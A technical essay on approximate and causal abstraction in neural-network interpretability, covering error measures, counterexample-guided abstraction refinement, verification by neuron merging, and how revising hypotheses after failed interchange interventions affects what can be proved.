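Girard and Pappas (2007) study systems with real-valued outputs in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*. An approximate bisimulation with precision δ is a relation between the states of two systems. Related states must have outputs that differ by at most δ, and each system must be able to match every move of the other so that the resulting states are also related. If the systems start in related states, each can therefore follow the other forever with outputs at most δ apart.

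Suppose a system replaces its state *x* with 0.5*x* + *u* at each step, where *u* is an input. An abstract version does the same and then rounds to the nearest tenth, which adds an error of up to 0.05. If the two states are at most 0.1 apart, then after the next step they are at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1 apart. So if they start at most 0.1 apart, the gap never exceeds 0.1, and if the abstract system stays below 5, the real one stays below 5.1.

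As in a refinement proof, checking one step is enough to cover every later step. This works here because the system halves existing errors at each step. If it doubled them, two systems that started in the same state could be more than 51 apart after ten steps.

### Approximate causal abstraction

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) relaxed exact abstraction in *Approximate Causal Abstractions* by measuring the largest distance between the two models' results over all the interventions considered. Geiger and colleagues, in their theory of causal abstraction for interpretability, give a more general form that requires three choices:

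- a function *Sim* that compares two high-level settings
- a probability distribution over interventions
- a statistic, such as the mean, that turns the comparisons into a single number.

For an intervention *i* drawn from the distribution, the score is the chosen statistic of

*Sim*(τ(Solve(*L*, *i*)), Solve(*H*, ω(*i*))).

These are the two sides of the equation for exact transformation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case in which the statistic is the mean and *Sim* is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If *Sim* is a distance and the statistic is the maximum, the score is the worst-case error.

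These choices can matter more than the models. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model can add only multiples of 10. The map rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. (They write this with the usual symbol for the remainder, but only rounding fits the values they allow.) For 12 + 13, adding and then rounding gives 20, and so does rounding and then adding. For 17 + 18, adding first gives 35, which rounds down to 30, but rounding first gives 10 + 10 = 20.

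The results differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise they agree. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so if all pairs are equally likely, the scores are:

| What one compares | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the sums | Mean | 4.5 |
| Distance between the sums | Maximum | 10 |
| Whether the sums are equal | Mean | 55% |

The mean error is 4.5, although no individual sum is off by that amount. If the high-level model gives 80, the worst-case error implies that the true total, rounded down, is at most 90. The mean doesn't give a tighter limit on any particular total. It does limit how often large errors occur, because the probability of an error of at least *k* is at most 4.5/*k*. For *k* = 10 this bound is 45%, which is the exact probability in this case.

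### Errors across levels of description

Researchers who simplify a network in stages need to know how the errors of the stages combine. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), Rischel and Weichwald defined an error measure for which the total error is at most the sum of the stages' errors. It compares probability distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, and takes the largest distance over interventions.

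*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) illustrates this error with a toy model of smoking and cancer. In the low-level model, the probability of cancer is 12% for people made not to smoke and 62% for people made to smoke. A high-level model that leaves out the environment gives 20% and 70%. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two models is about 0.077 for people made not to smoke and 0.060 for people made to smoke, so the error is the larger value, 0.077. Both high-level probabilities are 8 percentage points too high, but the distance gives more weight to the same change when the probability is closer to 0 or 1.

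To see why the errors add up, suppose an intermediate description *B* describes a network *A*, and an algorithm *C* describes *B*. For one intervention, we express all three results in the terms of *C*. The distance from *C*'s result to *A*'s is at most the distance from *C*'s to *B*'s plus the distance from *B*'s to *A*'s. The distance from *C*'s to *B*'s is the error in describing *B* by *C*. The distance from *B*'s to *A*'s is at most the error in describing *A* by *B*, because applying the same map to two distributions never increases the Jensen-Shannon distance between them.

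Ordinary distances between numbers lack this last property. The numbers 9.9 and 10 are 0.1 apart, but rounding them down to multiples of 10 gives 0 and 10. So a small error in the first stage can become a large one in the second.

Mean errors can add up in the same way if the distributions of interventions also match across levels. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a distance similar to Jensen-Shannon. But if researchers test the second stage on interventions that the first stage rarely produces, they cannot simply add the two averages.

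An abstraction can also have a low error because it contains almost no information. Zennaro and colleagues point out that mapping every variable to a single constant gives an error of 0, so they propose adding a penalty for lost information. To calculate it, they translate the high-level probabilities back to the low level, spreading them evenly over everything the abstraction merged or dropped, and compare the result with the original probabilities. In the smoking example, a high-level model with the right probabilities of cancer has an error of 0 but an information loss of about 0.44.

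### Errors across the steps of a computation

Errors also accumulate along a computation. Palumbo and colleagues divide a network into successive components and an interpretation into the same number of steps. They use maps in both directions between activations and abstract values. Their four main axioms result from two choices:

| | One step of the interpretation | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
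| Compare the abstract values at that point | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the result into the network and compare its final output | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

For component equivalence, we read the network's activations before a component, apply the matching step of the interpretation, and check that the result equals what we read after the component. For prefix equivalence, we run the interpretation from the original input without reading the network's activations along the way. Each axiom must hold at every component with probability at least 1 − ε for a randomly drawn input.

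Component equivalence is Hoare's square with a permitted failure rate of ε. Each step can add ε to the probability of disagreement, so the guaranteed agreement after *i* steps is 1 − *i*ε. For 24 components that are each wrong on 2% of inputs, the guarantee is 1 − 24 × 0.02 = 52%. With 50 components, it falls to zero. This worst case occurs if each component fails on a different 2% of inputs and no later step corrects the mistake. If the failures were independent, the guarantee for 24 components would be about 62%.

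For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues find no such bound without strong extra assumptions, such as that every component of the network is invertible.

They tested the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "*x*₀ or not *x*₂", and up to five variables. The network is right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, the first block lists the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block then test the formula with particular assignments, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons is active.

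In the simpler of two descriptions, a neuron is active if any of a few assignments makes the formula true. The other description uses small decision trees, which can also make a neuron inactive when a certain assignment makes the formula true. The table gives upper limits on the error rates with 95% confidence.

| Part of the interpretation | Abstract values wrong (prefix equivalence) | Network's answer changed (prefix replaceability) |
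|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple description is worse at predicting which neurons are active but better at predicting the network's answer. Its neurons together cover all 32 possible assignments, so it gives the right answer for every formula and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong, about 0.24% of the time. The agreement in outputs therefore shows that both solve the task, and someone who compared only outputs would choose the worse account of the neurons.

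Palumbo and colleagues also deliberately damaged the interpretation by replacing each clause in the list with a random one 1% of the time, which affects almost one formula in ten. The component errors of the later steps did not change, because each test starts from the network's real activations. The prefix error rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons (with decision trees) and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the final answer. The sum of the component errors would allow a final error of up to 28%. The actual error is much smaller because the last step needs only one active neuron, so many earlier mistakes don't change the answer. Component errors can therefore make an interpretation look better or worse than it is, so one has to measure the prefix error directly.

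The other case study is a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to an interpretation from earlier research, the network represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and picks the best-fitting answer. The interpretation matched the network on every test input, and the upper limit on its error was 0.03%.

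But this result depends on when two values count as equal. The intermediate values are real numbers, so they never match exactly without rounding, and the sines and cosines of the sum didn't match even when rounded to one decimal place. Palumbo and colleagues got a perfect match by treating two values as equal when they have the same effect on the later steps of both the network and the interpretation. This makes the test of intermediate values depend on outputs again. A distance between the values would measure how far the network is from computing the numbers in the interpretation.

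### Tests on systems with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations to find out which measures detect a wrong explanation. The systems include gas particles that follow a simple gas law, a compiled transformer that ranks numbers, and a processor simulated at the level of its transistors. They then deliberately broke each explanation and compared more than thirty measures. Measures based on interventions distinguished valid explanations from broken ones much more reliably than measures based on outputs, correlations or information.

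The Causal Abstraction Error averages the distance between the two models' results over random interventions. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it also disturbs the variables that the explanation ignores. If disturbing them changes the result, the explanation should have included them.

Six small experiments test these differences. In one, an output *y* normally copies a variable *m*, but the system also contains a backup path through two ignored variables, *a* and *b*, that makes *y* true if exactly one of them is true. Measures that never disturb *a* or *b* miss this path. In another, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *m* + 3, while the explanation has *m* = 3*x* and then ⅔*m* + 3. Every swap of *m* succeeds, because copying it from a source *x*′ gives 2*x*′ + 3 in both models. IIA is therefore 100%, although *m* has different values in the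 two models. Whether this difference is a mistake depends on whether the explanation may use different units. If it may, multiplying the system's *m* by 1.5 makes the match exact.

The Causal Abstraction Error detected all six faults, and Méloux and colleagues report that IIA detected only two. But their version of IIA seems to differ from the usual one. It detected a fault that appears only when a variable has a value that no input produces, and a normal swap never creates such a value. It also missed the fault in an explanation where *y* depends directly on *x* instead of on *m*. Swapping *m* should expose this fault, since it changes *y* in the system but not in the explanation.

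About 30 interventions were usually enough to detect the broken explanations, though rarer errors take correspondingly more. The evidence for disturbing ignored variables comes mainly from the small experiments, because most of the ten main systems have no such variables. The Causal Abstraction Error was tested as a mean, so it can be low even when a few errors are large.

### Which errors support a claim about the network

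Suppose a model helps with a request when a certain score is above 0, and an algorithm that describes the model never gives a dangerous request a score above −2. If the two scores differ by at most 1 on every input, the model's score for a dangerous request is at most −1, so the model refuses every dangerous request. If they differ by 0.01 on average, the model could still help with a dangerous request, because an error of 10 on one request in a thousand and no error on the rest gives that average.

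More generally, a small error supports different conclusions depending on how one measures it:

| Small error | What follows for the network |
|---|---|
| Largest distance over all ordinary inputs | It stays within any limit that the algorithm meets by a larger margin |
| Behavioural distance | Every formula in the matching logic has nearly the same value, with less weight on later steps |
| Mean distance on ordinary inputs | Averages are close, and large errors are rare for that distribution of inputs |
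| Share of ordinary inputs with different outputs | It breaks a requirement at most that much more often than the algorithm does |
| Share of failed swaps (100% minus IIA) | The algorithm usually predicts the results of such swaps |
| Component error | Little for a network with many components, unless the error is 0 |

Only the measures in the first two rows support a claim about every input. For the behavioural distance, this requires computing it for the whole system or proving a bound on it, because an estimate from samples doesn't cover the inputs that weren't sampled. The measures in the last two rows don't limit how often the network's ordinary outputs differ from the algorithm's, unless the component errors are small enough that their sum gives a useful bound.

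The first row requires a quantity with a margin. If a researcher compares only the final decisions, "help" or "refuse", the distance on each input is either 0 or 1. The largest distance is then less than 1 only if the network and the algorithm agree on every input, so allowing an approximate match doesn't help. To get a guarantee from an inexact abstraction, the researcher must compare the scores behind the decisions and show that the algorithm's scores for dangerous requests are far enough from the threshold.

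## Revising an abstraction after a counterexample

When an abstraction is too crude to prove what one wants, one can add detail and try again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents the standard procedure for doing this in program verification, known as CEGAR. "Refinement" here means making the abstraction finer. Researchers who find that an algorithm doesn't quite fit a neural network also revise and retest, but their revisions lack the property that makes CEGAR reliable.

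### The loop

CEGAR takes a system with finitely many states and a property, such as "the system never reaches state 5":

1. Group the states into blocks, and treat each block as one state of an abstract model. The model can step from one block to another if any state in the first can step to any state in the second.
2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds, stop, because it also holds for the real system.
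3. If it fails, take the abstract run that violates it and replay this run on the real system. If the real system can follow the run, stop and report a bug.
4. Otherwise the run is a spurious counterexample, a failure that the real system cannot produce. Find the block where the replay got stuck, split it to rule out this run, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a counter can hold any number from 0 to 7. It starts at 0 and adds 2 modulo 8 at each step, so it runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and back to 0. To prove that it never reaches 5, we start by grouping the states into two blocks, {5} and everything else. The abstract model can step from the large block to {5} because 3 + 2 = 5. This counterexample is spurious because the real counter goes from 0 to 2. We therefore split 3, the state that allowed the abstract step, from the large block.

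| Large block | Abstract run to 5 | Step that makes it possible | Split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | large block, 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | large block, 3, 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 7 | large block, 1, 3, 5 | 7 to 1 | 7 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | none | | |

After three splits the large block contains only the even numbers. Every step from an even number leads to another even number, so the abstract model can't leave the block and the property holds. "The counter is even" is an invariant, like those that took most of the effort in the seL4 proof. Nobody had to think of this one, because splitting the block after each failed attempt produced it.

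A block where a replay gets stuck contains states that the replay reached, states that can take the next abstract step, and usually some that are neither. A split has to separate the reached states from those that can take the step, but the others can go on either side. The table keeps them with the reached states. Clarke and colleagues put them with the states that can take the step, which on this counter splits off 0, 2, 4 and 6 in turn and takes four rounds. They prove that finding the split with the fewest new blocks is NP-hard, so they use a fast rule that may create more blocks than necessary.

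### Why the loop is sound and when it ends

The function that sends each state to its block satisfies a refinement mapping's conditions on initial states and steps. This needs no separate proof for each system, because the abstract model is defined to permit every step that some state in a block can take. So every real run maps to an abstract run. If 5 has a block of its own and no abstract run reaches that block, no real run reaches 5.

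This remains true after each split, since we build the new model by the same rule. At every stage, a proof on the abstract model also holds for the real system and a counterexample confirmed by the replay is a real bug, so an abstraction that is too crude can delay the answer but can't make it wrong.

The loop ends because every split adds at least one block. The counter has eight states, so after at most six splits each state would have its own block and the abstract model would be the counter itself. A system with infinitely many states has no such limit, so the loop may run forever.

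Some counterexamples are infinite. Clarke and colleagues describe a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into a block called "go", the abstract model can stay in "go" forever, which violates the requirement that the light always turns red again. To replay an endless loop, it is enough to follow it once more than there are real states in its smallest block, because by then some real state must have occurred twice. The real light can spend two steps in "go" but not three, so this counterexample is spurious. (The theorem as printed stops after two steps, when the real light still matches.)

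The main test of CEGAR was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. Engineers had already simplified its design by hand from about 61,500 lines to 10,600, but two leading verification programs still failed on it. With CEGAR, Clarke and colleagues removed 144 variables from the model, refined it three times, and found a previously unknown bug.

### Smaller networks that stand in for larger ones

Verifying a neural network gets much harder as the network grows, so it helps to verify a smaller one in its place. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build the smaller network by merging neurons. To prove that an output never exceeds some limit, they ensure the smaller network's output is at least as large as the original's on every input.

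Suppose two neurons contribute

8 ReLU(4*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 4 ReLU(2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂)

to the output, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The merged neuron gets the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights, which gives 12 ReLU(4*x*₁ − *x*₂). Since the inputs are never negative, this is never smaller than the original. Its maximum is 48, while the true maximum is 40. If the limit is 50, the single merged neuron is enough for a proof. If the limit is 45, the verifier reports the input 1, 0 as a counterexample. The original network gives only 40 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the merged neuron has to be split again.

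This rule works for neurons that push the output up through positive weights. Other neurons need similar rules, and the program must first replace any neuron that has mixed effects with up to four copies, each with a single kind of effect. After a spurious counterexample, the program splits off the neuron whose weights and value on that input changed the most in merging. In the worst case, it undoes every merger and verifies the original network.

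Elboher and colleagues tested this on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They ran an existing verifier with and without merging, allowing 20 hours per query. The median times are for queries that both versions solved.

| | With merging | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety properties proved or refuted, out of 90 | 58 | 35 |
| Median time | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| Robustness queries solved, out of 900 | 805 | 893 |
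| Median time | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

Merging usually saved a great deal of time, but on the robustness queries it also left more of them unsolved.

For image-recognition networks, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, delete parts of the network instead. They let some neurons in a late layer take any value within precomputed bounds, and remove whatever served only to compute those neurons. Each refinement restores some of the deleted parts. Over 900 queries, the verifier with this method solved 1.13 times as many as the verifier alone, and took 15.7% less time on average on the queries both solved. Proofs mostly needed only a small network, but when the property was false, the program often had to restore the whole network before it found a real counterexample.

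*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), uses the loop to explain single decisions. An explanation here is a set of pixels that, if they keep their values, guarantee the same answer however the other pixels vary within a given range. The program tries dropping one pixel at a time and checks each attempt on a network with merged neurons, whose outputs are ranges that contain the original network's outputs. If the check fails, the program runs the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is real, the pixel stays in the explanation. If it is spurious, the program moves to a slightly larger network.

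This reduced computing time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for everyday objects and 56% for traffic signs, compared with running every check on the full network. All the resulting explanations are guaranteed to determine the network's answer, whereas at most 25% of those found by two popular sampling-based methods did so.

Verifiers can also keep all the neurons and approximate what each one does. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 paper, treats a spurious counterexample as evidence of which neurons the verifier approximated too loosely and considers separate cases for those neurons first.

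These small networks do not explain how the large one works. A merged neuron need not represent anything a person would recognize, because its errors only have to be in the direction that keeps the verification sound.

### Three ways to respond to a failed swap

In causal abstraction, a counterexample is an interchange intervention after which the network and the algorithm give different outputs. The researcher has already run the network, so the failure is real and there is no need to replay it. It refutes the combined claim that this algorithm describes the network under this map on these inputs, so the researcher can give up the algorithm, the map, or the set of inputs.

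| What changes | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Replacing the bit *B* by the signed difference *D* in the network for the larger of two numbers | The algorithm becomes more like the network, and any safety proof about the old algorithm needs redoing |
| The map | Rotating the hidden layer of the AND network by 20° | A flexible enough map can absorb any failure |
| The inputs | Excluding sentences about kisses and necklaces from the claim about GPT-2's circuit | The claim no longer covers those inputs, which users can still enter |

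Sometimes we can narrow down the fault by logic. If two sources produce the same activations at the chosen location but the algorithm requires different outputs, no map at that location can work. This happened when we assigned the wrong neurons to the first equality variable in the shapes network. If two sources give a variable the same value but have different effects on the same base, no algorithm that uses this variable can succeed under this map. This happened with *B*. In such cases, either the variable leaves out something that matters, or the map includes something that doesn't belong to the variable.

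To attribute a failure to the algorithm alone, researchers have to rule out every map they would accept, at every location. A short argument excluded all linear maps for the AND network and the roundabout algorithm. For a language model, researchers usually know only that their search found nothing, which is why the failure to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 was ambiguous. The conclusion also depends on which maps researchers allow, so they need to choose them before seeing the failures.

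### Clues in the pattern of failures

The method of Li and colleagues can show what is missing. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

One experiment trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", where *a*, *b* and *c* are simple comparisons between parts of the input. The initial algorithm had only one variable, the final answer. Distributed alignment search found a location partway through the network where swaps of this variable succeeded about 78% of the time. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "*a* and *b*" was true.

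This pattern makes sense if the location contains only *c*. For inputs where "*a* and *b*" is false, *c* is the final answer, so swaps among them work. For inputs where it is true, the answer is true whatever *c* is, so swaps among them also work. The failures come from swaps between the two groups. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each true half the time, such a location should give an accuracy of 13/16, or 81%, which is close to the observed figure.

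Li and colleagues therefore added "*a* and *b*" to the algorithm as a separate variable. It fitted almost perfectly at one location and partly at an earlier one. When they sorted the inputs again at the earlier location, they found *a*. Starting from the answer alone, they recovered the formula's structure in two rounds. They conclude that the network uses this formula rather than the equivalent "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)".

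A different pattern suggests that the map is at fault. Li and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 for a representation of the language spoken in a city, using a version of distributed alignment search that also tries to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. Accuracy on held-out swaps was only 14.3%. Within each of the two main groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, it was about 98%. But a swap within a group shouldn't change the language, so a map that did nothing would also pass. The groups differ in language, the variable the map was supposed to capture, which suggests that the map mostly missed it. Li and colleagues also attribute the failure to the map, which they think preserved the other attributes by discarding most of the information about language.

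Their method can also narrow the inputs that a hypothesis covers in a way that others can check. Gemma 2 read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the right statement by its position in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in between. On new inputs, a rule that accepted only these four positions was 90% accurate, and a classifier that used the model's internal features was 98% accurate. Without such a rule, nobody could tell whether the hypothesis applies to an untested input.

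### Combining several algorithms

When an algorithm fails on some inputs, a researcher can describe those inputs with another algorithm instead of excluding them. Geiger and colleagues (2021) looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider this too rigid because one failed swap breaks up a set. They divide the inputs among several algorithms and let the researcher choose the accuracy each must reach.

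GPT-2 Small was trained to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, the network stores the three numbers separately, and by the eleventh it stores only their total. In the layers between, no single algorithm matches the network's behavior every time activations are swapped between inputs. An algorithm that first adds *x* and *y* matches some swaps, and so does one that keeps *z* separate.

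A combined model assigns each input to one of these algorithms, or to a trivial one that specifies only that the network computes the total, not how. The trivial algorithm is always right but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a hypothesis by the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms. A stronger hypothesis tends to be less accurate, and the accuracy threshold limits how much accuracy can be traded for strength. To build the combined model, they find the largest set of inputs on which any one algorithm reaches the threshold, remove those inputs, and repeat.

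The gain from combining algorithms was clearest on a second task, which has 64 possible logical expressions. At a required accuracy of 100%, no single algorithm in the highlighted comparisons covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself, so combining them added nothing.

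These figures need some care because the same swaps are used to assign inputs to groups and to compute the score, which counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. If two algorithms each covered 44% of the inputs, only 39% of all possible swaps would be within a group. The procedure also produces a list of inputs for each algorithm, but no reason why the network should treat them differently. Pîslar and colleagues give an example of a possible reason, which is that the network adds in a different order depending on the size of *x*.

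### Automatic revision

Language models can now propose the revisions. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent must state a falsifiable hypothesis about what one part of a circuit computes. If a test refutes it, the agent must explain why the hypothesis failed and restrict the next one accordingly.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop for descriptions of single features. The agent revises its first description up to four times, and all the versions are then ranked on seven measures. A revised version came first for about 80% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and for 64% with GPT-4o-mini. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because with one original and four revisions, a random ranking would also put a revision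 first 80% of the time. A better test would compare the original with the final revision on new examples.

### Why revision alone proves nothing

CEGAR's abstract model allows everything that the real system can do, so passing the check is a proof. A causal hypothesis predicts one particular output for each swap, and nothing guarantees that the network's output will match. A revised algorithm that passes every sampled swap is therefore no closer to being proved than the first version, although it may describe the network much better.

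The two methods also differ in their worst case. If CEGAR has to split every block, it is slow but still gives a correct answer. In causal abstraction, a researcher who responds to every failure by adding detail to the algorithm may end up with a copy of the network, which is perfectly accurate but explains nothing.

Revision can also raise a hypothesis's test score without making it more accurate. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a hypothesis, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on a separate sample of 100 swaps. The best score will be about 87% by luck alone. If the researcher designs each version to fix the failures of the last and tests it on the same swaps, the score can rise further without improving on new swaps.

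The simplest remedy is to test each revision on swaps that weren't used to design it. If each of 100 revisions gets its own new sample of *n* swaps, keeping 95% confidence across all of them only raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score from 3/*n* to 7.6/*n*. Asiaee's confidence sequences let researchers check the results of one hypothesis as often as they like, but each revised hypothesis needs a new sequence. Researchers can use failures found by an adaptive search to design the next revision, as long as the final score comes from other swaps.

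An explanation can grow with every exception even if it is tested on new samples. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanations by their complexity as well as their faithfulness. A revision that repairs three swaps by adding three special cases would then be little improvement.

Testing on new samples also doesn't reveal that a map succeeds through a path the network doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a version of Makelov and colleagues' example and asks for separate evidence about what the unmodified network computes before anyone claims to have found its mechanism.

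For the loop to produce a proof, one has to replace the sample of swaps with a verifier that covers every case, and revise the hypothesis until the verifier proves that no swap fails. This would be easier if the algorithm gave a range of scores instead of a single one, because the verifier would only have to prove that the network's score always lies within the range. The algorithm would then be an over-approximation, as in CEGAR, and one could respond to a failure by widening a range, provided that the wider range still rules out what the safety requirement forbids.
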